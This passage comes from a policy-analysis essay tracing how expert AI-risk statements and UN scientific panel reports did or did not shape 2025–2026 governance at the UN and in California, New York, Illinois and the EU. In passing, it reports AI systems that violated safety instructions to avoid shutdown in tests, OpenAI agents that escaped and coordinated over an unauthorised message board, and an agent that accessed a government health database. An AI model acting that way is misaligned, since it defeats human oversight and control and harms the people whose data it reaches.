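As far as the public record shows, the report did not affect Britain's change of direction. A cabinet paper showing that ministers considered closing the institute but kept it because of the report's findings would be good evidence that the report had limited the change.

### Statements without incidents, and incidents without statements

Comparing the cases helps show the relative importance of incidents and statements better than any single case does. The superintelligence statement had famous signers but no accompanying dramatic incident, and more than ten months passed before a prominent American politician proposed the ban it called for. Nobel laureates backed the economists' statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released in July 2026, yet none of the three legislators' texts mentions it. Britain had an official scientific report but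 no comparable incident, and its government moved in the opposite direction. By contrast, the White House restricted AI models in the spring and summer of 2026 because of their capabilities, before the employees published a letter.

This pattern suggests that incidents and new capabilities mostly determined when governments acted in 2026, but it is less informative about what they decided to do. The state sponsors and Sanders both reacted to the summer's incidents but proposed different remedies, each resembling a demand that experts had already published. Peter Haas's account of expert communities predicts this, since he expects officials to look for ideas after a crisis. If no scientists or employees had published proposals, the same legislators would probably still have demanded action in September, but they might have proposed a network security rule instead.

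The comparison may also underestimate the effect of the older warnings, because these governments had all heard about AI risk before. A government can restrict a model for its capabilities only if somebody can assess them. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a few months after the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement, and the Trump administration kept it under another name. If the 2023 warnings helped bring about the institute, and its staff did the testing that led officials to restrict the models in 2026, the warnings may have had a delayed effect. Researchers could look for evidence of the warnings' influence in the institute's founding documents, but a mention of them would not be enough, because the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the year before could also have prompted the government to create it.

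## UN votes, texts and participation

Governments rarely publish their internal papers debating AI policy, but they leave a fuller public record when they negotiate at the United Nations. A recorded vote shows which states opposed a text, and their diplomats give the official reason in an "explanation of vote". Successive drafts show what negotiators added and removed. The rank of the delegates a government sends to a meeting and the money it contributes are rough guides to how much it cares. When scientists publish a report before a negotiation, researchers can check whether later texts use its findings.

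The main limitation of these records is that they mostly cover what governments do at the UN. The General Assembly can create a committee or convene a conference, but its resolutions generally cannot oblige a government to change its own AI policy. A state can vote for a scientific panel and then ignore everything the panel writes, so UN records are better evidence of opposition than of influence on policy.

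### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Member states had already decided to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on technology. The red-lines and superintelligence statements came out in autumn 2025, so they cannot have caused that decision. The 2023 statements and the release of ChatGPT both came early enough to have contributed, so the timing does not separate their effects.

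Under the resolution, the Panel's 40 members summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but they cannot prescribe policy. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They can add short thematic briefs to their annual report, and their co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

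The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. Two ambassadors chair each meeting and write a summary, which states do not have to approve. Governments do not have to respond to the Panel's report either. In 2027, the next co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which is the closest the process comes to a joint decision. These understandings will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

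At one point in the negotiations, the plan was more ambitious than the final resolution. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), from June 2025, provided for a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact. By the fourth revision, dated 17 July, governments were to negotiate a declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse. The final text replaced the negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration. A researcher who compared only the June draft with the final resolution would miss the declaration, because it appears in neither.

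| Subject | Second revision, June 2025 | Fourth revision, July 2025 | Final resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint text on AI governance | A chapter in the review of the Compact | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Military AI | Mentioned only in describing the Compact | Outside the work of both bodies | Outside the work of both bodies |
| Members' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
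| Nominations by governments | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Briefings to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Future of both bodies | The Assembly "shall" review them | The Assembly "may" consider continuing them | The Assembly "may" consider continuing them |

The declaration would not have been binding, but each government would have had to accept or reject particular sentences about AI, and researchers could have compared those sentences with the Panel's findings. The drafts do not show who objected to it. The United States is an obvious candidate because it was hostile to global governance of AI a few weeks later, but any of the 193 member states could have asked for the change.

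Negotiators also strengthened parts of the text, notably the rules on conflicts of interest. The European Union may deserve some credit for this, since its representative told the Assembly that the bloc had consistently prioritised the Panel's independence. The exclusion of military AI widened with each draft. In the third revision, also published in June, it applied to the resolution itself, and by July it covered everything the two bodies do.

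### From consensus to a recorded vote

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote, which means only that no state thought the text was worth opposing publicly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that at the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI text too but did not. Within a month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was telling the Security Council that his country rejected global governance of AI.

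In February 2026, the General Assembly had to appoint the 40 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended for the Artificial Intelligence Panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday noted that America's European allies voted in favour. The Panel had broad support, but 72 member states did not vote.

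The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She objected to the UN's role before the Panel had written anything, so no scientific finding could have answered her objection. Two Americans serve on the Panel anyway, as do two Chinese scientists.

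Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, whom he accused of close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Scoring abstentions as mild opposition to scientific advice would therefore misclassify Ukraine's vote. The UN's account gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay or Tunisia.

Some of the Panel's supporters also made requests of it. China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to develop or govern AI, as a "core issue". The British delegate urged the members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

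### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The members write that reliable ways to control highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Developers also design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

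The Panel found that about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, and 15% is in China. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The members argue that these countries need the capacity to influence how companies develop AI, not just access to AI products.

Maria Ressa, one of the co-chairs, told reporters at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half. In the United Nations transcript, she calls it "the minimum we all agree on". The report's disclaimer makes a weaker claim, describing a "broad consensus" and adding that no member has to endorse every point. The report does not record who dissented, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the American and Chinese members all accept the finding about control.

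A reporter at the launch asked whether the Panel would repeat the experience of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which spent decades describing the science without getting governments to act on it. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make its evidence less credible. He pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, which governments approve line by line. This process exposes the science to bargaining, but it also means governments have accepted the wording. The AI Panel has avoided the bargaining, and as a result no government has had to accept its wording.

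The Panel also separates science from policy less strictly than Bengio suggested. The members write that a Global Fund on AI "may help" poorer countries. Guterres had already proposed the fund, so if states later create it and cite the report, the citation will be weak evidence of the Panel's influence.

Governments may also have influenced the report. Bengio recalled that on 19 June, less than two weeks before publication, member states had questioned the co-chairs at length about the AI divide and the concentration of power, which are both prominent in the report. The scientists probably cared about these subjects already, but when a government and the Panel agree that capacity matters, it isn't obvious who persuaded whom. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a critique in which Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others argue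 that the report does not establish the Panel's independence.

### Which findings reached the Geneva summary

Five days after publication, governments met in Geneva for the first Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 170 countries and 4,200 participants, and Tanner and colleagues say all 193 member states took part. Some of the difference may come from people who were in Geneva for other technology meetings that week. A rise from one of these figures to another at the next Dialogue, such as from 3,000 participants to 4,200, would therefore not show that participation had grown.

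A delegate's rank is more informative than attendance alone. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. The administration had voted against the Panel but did not boycott the meeting. It would probably have sent someone more senior, though, if it had expected the meeting to matter.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence". These were that AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, that deep divides in skills and infrastructure persist, that developers and governments must protect human rights and especially children, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. All of this is compatible with the Panel's report,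 but most of it was already in the resolution that created the Dialogue.

| Finding in the Panel's report | Already a theme of the 2025 resolution? | In the co-chairs' four areas? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help with health, science and education | Yes, as a contribution to development | Yes |
| Countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it | Capacity, but not the contrast with access | Yes, in similar words |
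| AI affects human rights, including children's rights | Human rights, but not children | Yes, with emphasis on children |
| Rules on AI are fragmented | Yes, as a need for compatible approaches | Yes |
| A few firms in two countries dominate advanced AI | Only as "digital divides" | Only as divides in computing power and skills |
| Reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking | Only as a general need for human oversight | No |
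| Developers design most safety tests themselves | No | No |
| AI can erode the shared reality that democracy needs | No | No |

The co-chairs borrowed the resolution's wording. Their list of AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" appears in the resolution in the same order. So they could have written most of their four areas without the Panel's report.

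There are two possible exceptions, both of which may well have come from the Panel. The co-chairs wrote that countries need "capacity, not access alone", which resembles one of the report's headings, and they singled out children, whom the resolution never mentions. The Panel may have supplied the contrast between capacity and access, but the developing countries in the Group of 77 had already demanded "robust capacity-building" when the Assembly adopted the resolution. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had also adopted a declaration on protecting children online three weeks before the Dialogue.

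Consultations before the meeting help explain why control is missing. More than 1,500 written submissions came in over six months, mostly before the Panel had published anything. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Panel's most alarming finding therefore reached governments whose main priority was capacity-building.

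Participants discussed safety at the Dialogue, although the co-chairs left it out of their points of convergence. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, published by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes speakers complaining of safety systems without enough evidence or human oversight. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. The most likely explanation for the omission is that the co-chairs saw too little agreement on safety.

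### The Security Council in September

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate among world leaders in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, later gave a figure of 135 leaders. Both figures measure visibility, so a president who praised AI's benefits for farmers would count as much as one who demanded a treaty.

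The finding about control reached the Security Council on 23 September, when France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke as the Panel's co-chair, together with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The Panel had just published a thematic brief on AI agents, which described how OpenAI's escaped agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Publishing a thematic brief let the Panel respond faster than it could have by waiting for its next annual report.

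France might well have called the meeting without the Panel. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, company leaders were asking for a slowdown, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. France was also already active on AI and held the Council's rotating presidency, which let it choose the subject. The Panel gave the meeting a credible speaker, but there is no sign that France called the meeting because of it.

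The governments that spoke mostly disagreed about who should act. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, quotes the French foreign minister calling for common rules within the UN and the British foreign secretary for more transparency from companies. A Russian diplomat agreed that human control comes first but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In these accounts, nobody denied that controlling advanced AI is a problem. The United States and Russia could accept the science and still reject international rules.

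### Bridgetown and the request for a framework

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were expected. Norway and Finland, which sent ministers, had issued their own call for control of the most advanced models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by then.

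The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its title, its main request is for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep advanced AI under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Norwegian and Finnish call. If so, the point about control came at least partly from two governments that had organised outside the UN.

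Guterres's request for a framework to manage AI risks was his own, not a decision by the summit. In a report by allAfrica (2026), he speaks of a call from Bridgetown for states to "begin discussions" on the framework. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reports a stronger request, for states "to develop within the next year" a framework with independent oversight. A single meeting could satisfy the first version, while the second requires an agreed text by November 2027. Gill had said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

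A Secretary-General's requests do not bind governments. Guterres can propose, convene and embarrass, but only states can adopt a framework. He leaves office at the end of December, eleven months before his own deadline. States had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke, but he said he would advise that person to take the control of AI seriously.

The proposal is the clearest case of someone using the Panel's findings. Guterres asked for common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, which would address the Panel's finding that developers mostly test their own models. He also cited a new brief in which the Panel makes no recommendations but points out the value of countries testing AI in their own languages. But Guterres had selected the Panel's members and wanted it to succeed, so his use of its work is weak evidence about governments that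 were less keen.

The next day he repeated the proposal at a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him urging states to use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common standards for the most advanced systems. He spent much of the speech on targeting, nuclear command and autonomous weapons, all of which the Panel's mandate excludes, so Council members can't turn to the UN's own scientists on some of their most important questions.

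China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN the "main channel" for governing technology and warned against "technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He presumably had American limits on chip exports in mind. Such general support for the UN requires little of China. If the Chinese government agreed to place a specific duty on its own developers, that would be evidence of a commitment. Xinhua's accounts of the debate contain speeches but no Council decision.

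### Can the leading AI powers ignore the UN?

Supporters of the UN's work can argue that it is too early to look for changed policies. The Panel is less than a year old, and its members' terms run until February 2029. Meanwhile, it gives every government the same evidence. Tanner and colleagues summarise a Brookings Institution discussion in which some anonymous participants thought the report had already extended the UN's work on AI from capacity-building to safety and security.

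Participants in that discussion also said that the risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report* (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. If this is right, a scientific assessment has influenced how a leading AI power organises the subject, even though no treaty required it. The speakers are anonymous and the summary does not name a law, but someone who reads Chinese could check the claim by comparing drafts of Chinese AI laws from before and after the report.

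The UN also includes countries that other forums leave out. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, since all UN members belong to the Assembly that created the Dialogue, but he probably meant something close to the Panel's point. The Dialogue almost certainly widened participation, but it has influence only if the new participants then do something they would not otherwise have done.

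One objection to relying on the UN is that the countries taking part in its work do not build the most advanced AI. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models. The United States voted against the Panel, and China can praise the UN while building a rival organization, the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish. Most participants in the Brookings discussion seem to have shared this concern and doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific issues. By October the two governments had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, apparently without needing the UN to get it. The Center on International Cooperation lists that deal separately from the UN's processes.

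This objection is convincing when the aim is to limit what American or Chinese companies may train, because votes from other countries cannot enforce such a limit without those two governments. It is weaker for measures a country can take itself. Gill noted that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Without needing permission from the US government, a country can set up such a team or test a chatbot in its own language before a ministry buys it.

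Mottley went further and said that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale, but so far she has only described the idea. Barbados is too small a market to impose this condition alone, but a company might accept it from fifty countries at once. The UN is one of the few places where fifty small countries could agree on it. If they did, and some of them had learned about the problem from the Panel, the UN would have had leverage over the companies despite American opposition.

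### Before the New York Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report will come out before then. Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, so governments will soon have to decide whether to keep it.

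The drafts of the "common understandings" will be the best evidence. A researcher should look for ideas that are in the Panel's reports but not in the 2025 resolution, such as independent testing of advanced models, and check which governments had already supported them. If such an idea first appears in a draft after the Panel's report and remains after negotiation with the United States and China, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence. If loss of control is in an early draft but is later removed, the record may at least show who removed it.

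It also matters whether any government takes up Guterres's request. A group of states could propose a draft resolution that assigns someone to negotiate a framework by a set date. The new Secretary-General may repeat the request, which would keep it under discussion but not make it a decision by states. If neither has happened by May, the one-year deadline will be close to meaningless.

Attendance will be worth checking again, mainly for the rank of the American and Chinese delegates and their authority to negotiate. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (January 2026) warned against two days of "scripted national statements" and suggested using the months between the Dialogues to build on areas of agreement. Working meetings in early 2027 would therefore be a better sign than higher attendance in May. So would voluntary contributions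 from governments, which are encouraged under the resolution and expected to be public for transparency.

The most important signs of policy change may appear in national governments. For example, a health ministry in a country that attended the Geneva Dialogue might start testing AI systems in local languages and cite the Panel's November brief in its budget request. An evaluator would have to rule out that the ministry had planned the testing before the brief, was reacting to an incident, or was following a donor's conditions. If none of these applied, the request would be better evidence that the UN had changed policy than all 128 speeches.

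## Binding rules compared with what the statements asked for

No UN decision on AI so far obliges a company to do anything, but a national or state law can. The most demanding test of a statement is therefore whether any of its requests has become a binding commitment, meaning a legal duty that applies to an identifiable party and can be enforced by a penalty or other means. The table shows preference attainment, which is whether rules matched the statements' requests as of early December 2026. A match does not prove that the statement influenced the rule.

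| Request | Who asked | Closest law, bill or promise | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed |
| International agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | None | Absent |
| Tools for pacing automated AI development | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Developers' promise in the Paris Call to be able to halt a model, even in training | Voluntary, and only part of the request |
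| Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Pause letter, 2023 | S. 4214, which would halt data-centre construction instead | Proposed, loosely related |
| Liability for harm | Pause letter, 2023 | A duty of care in a US Senate draft | Proposed |
| New regulatory authorities for AI | Pause letter, 2023 | New York's AI office, from 2027 | Enacted |

Legislators have enacted none of the three principal requests (the first three in the table). They have met one other request, from the pause letter's long and broad list.

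The signers of the red-lines call had less than four weeks before their deadline. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, since February 2025, but that was seven months before the call. The Norwegian and Finnish call for control of advanced models is closest to the organisers' more modest goal of a UN resolution or a ministers' statement. It would meet that goal only if the states behind it negotiated bans, and they do not appear to have started.

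The table shows almost nothing binding that the scientists achieved through their statements, but experts have also influenced laws in other ways. The best documented case is in California.

### The California bill that failed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored a bill called SB 1047. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's successor, developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut the whole system down, and hire independent auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model killed someone or damaged property, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

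Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell publicly supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Other famous scientists had criticized the bill, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who argued in Fortune that it would harm academic research and open models.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and said that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then commissioned a report on what should replace the bill from a new body, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li, one of the bill's best-known scientific critics, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino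 Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

### How the experts' report entered the law

Wiener introduced the successor bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025. The first version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), was a single paragraph declaring an intention to pass safeguards for advanced models that might include the working group's findings. The group had not published any findings yet, so they cannot have persuaded Wiener to mention them. He presumably referred to the governor's own experts because he wanted a bill that Newsom would sign.

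In February Wiener added protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers to the bill. The working group published its final report on 17 June. In July he added requirements that developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. By 11 September the committee's staff were quoting the experts' advice beside the matching provisions, topic by topic. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), credits the working group with "sound principles" and cites its report as evidence of the risks.

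Few AI laws have such a full record of expert advice, but the report was less original than that record suggests. Wiener proposed safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster in SB 1047 before the working group existed, so the claim that the group supplied those ideas fails a hoop test. The group more plausibly influenced one detail of the reporting system. The experts recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and the law requires the state's emergency office to accept reports from the public. The committee's summary of SB 1047 includes nothing similar.

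| What the working group advised | What the enacted law does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose risks and how they reduce them | Requires developers with revenue over $500 million to publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Close |
| Combine developers' mandatory incident reports with users' voluntary ones | Gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents and lets the public report too | Close |
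| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but not contractors | Partial |
| Have independent experts evaluate safety practices | Requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved, but no audit | Weak |
| Keep the means to update the law's thresholds as technology changes | Lets a state department recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass | Weak |
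| Avoid thresholds based on a company's size | Puts the heaviest duties only on companies with revenue over $500 million | Contrary |

An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. On audits, legislators adopted the industry's position rather than the working group's.

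The industry lost on the company-size threshold, which legislators kept even though three trade groups had quoted the experts' warning against such thresholds. By then the governor, the committee's staff and the bill's critics were all citing the experts' report, each choosing the passages that helped them. This is symbolic use, but it also meant that both sides had accepted the report as a standard for judging the bill.

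The committee's staff made much less use of the signed statements. They mentioned the 2023 extinction-risk statement once, to show that experts worry about losing control of AI, and did not link any provision to it. They relied more on the first *International AI Safety Report*, from which they took their categories of risk and the "evidence dilemma".

The safety report may also have influenced the wording of SB 53 without being credited. Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that advanced AI might cause catastrophes through "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) quotes a sentence from the safety report that lists the same three dangers in the same order. SB 53's drafters probably took the phrase from Bengio and his colleagues, directly or through another document.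 A citation count would miss such borrowing, but the phrase appears only in the findings, so it is evidence of conceptual use at most.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

At least four things could explain why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed: the governor's commission, more specific proposals, a narrower bill and greater acceptance by industry. More specific proposals are the easiest explanation to dismiss, because SB 1047 was at least as detailed as SB 53.

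The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) credits the commission, saying that the new law "builds on" its report's recommendations, and includes praise for the law from the three leaders of the working group. But Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts most of its duties on the richest companies. If he had meant that objection literally, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The burden on developers changed far more between the two bills than the range of models covered, so that burden probably mattered more to him than he admitted.

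The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what Wiener gave up: the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the fines tied to computing costs. Anthropic supported the narrower bill, writing that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill and would formalise practices that Anthropic and its competitors already followed. Other parts of the industry still objected. Industry acceptance was therefore partial, and because it resulted largely from narrowing the bill, it is hard to count as a separate cause.

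Most likely, Newsom could accept SB 53 because it required little of companies, and the report gave him a respectable reason to sign after a public veto. He had said he was waiting for the science, so he might well have vetoed a similar bill in early 2025. If so, the commission had more influence over whether and when California got a law than over its contents. Wiener thanked the governor for working with him to refine the bill, so there may be notes of what Newsom's staff asked him to change, which would be better evidence than anything either man has published.

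The scientists who backed SB 1047 may deserve some indirect credit for SB 53. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, and probably no commission. The scientists helped to start the process that ended in SB 53 only if SB 1047 would have failed to pass the legislature without their support. Interviews with legislators who were undecided in August 2024 could help to establish whether it would have.

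### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without any comparable commission. As passed, the bill barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to change it. She complained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

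The March 2026 amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law and dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The sponsors of New York's act, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, cited the *International AI Safety Report* when Hochul signed it. The legislature had passed the act six months earlier, so the citation is weak evidence that the report influenced the drafting. The Future of Privacy Forum says California's SB 1047 inspired the original bill. Scientists who supported SB 1047 may therefore have indirectly helped New York's bill, even though SB 1047 failed.

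Illinois went further than either state. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the result (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California had dropped this requirement ten months before Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. The auditors will check whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow a poor framework perfectly and still release something dangerous.

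OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the state House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and three weeks before the company employees' letter, so neither can explain the law. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned other incidents, including an attack on a water utility, and alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee that aligned state laws could in effect set a national direction. Incidents, new capabilities and the companies' wish for uniform rules all explain the law better than a signed statement does.

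| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, amended | Illinois law | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can authorities keep a dangerous model off the market? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Independent checks | Annual audit | None required | No annual audit | Annual audit from 2028 | External evaluation, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
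| Largest fine | 30% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Scientists' main role | Public support | Governor's commission | Report cited by sponsors | No prominent role | Drafting |

None of the three enacted state laws gives officials the power to stop a release. Newsom vetoed a bill that contained such a power, and Hochul had a similar provision removed before her state's act took effect. This suggests that governors will accept disclosure and reporting duties but resist a power to block releases, which is what supporters of red lines or a ban most need.

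Three laws are too few to prove that rule, and they are not independent. New York amended its act to match California's, and Illinois modelled its law on both. This copying makes any influence the Californian experts had more important. Lawmakers told Dougherty that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market.

### Scientists as drafters in Europe

In the European Union, scientists influenced the rules by writing part of them. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act does not specify how companies should do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, and published the final version on 10 July 2025.

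Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, one of the groups that worked on the code's safety and security chapter. The chapter requires companies to examine four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company must state in advance which risks it considers acceptable, and must usually bring in independent evaluators.

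The code is much stronger than an ordinary promise because it is a way to comply with a binding law. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties bind Meta anyway. A company that does not sign must show regulators that it meets those duties another way. The Act gave the Commission power to fine companies from August 2026 and to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

Influence is easier to show here than for a signed statement, because the drafters clearly affected the text. It is still hard to tell how the text would have differed with other drafters. The Commission would have found another chair if Bengio had declined, and the Act had already fixed the main duties. Companies, campaigners and governments also commented on each draft. Bengio's influence is whatever another competent expert would have left out or failed to defend.

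The published drafts could help a researcher identify the chairs' influence by revealing a duty that is in neither the Act nor the companies' earlier safety policies, and that survived objections from industry. Minutes showing that the chairs insisted on that duty would be nearly conclusive evidence. Working as drafters also limits scientists' freedom. Bengio could specify how a company should test for loss of control, but he could not use the code to prohibit superintelligence, because the legislature had not done so.

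### Voluntary agreements in autumn 2026

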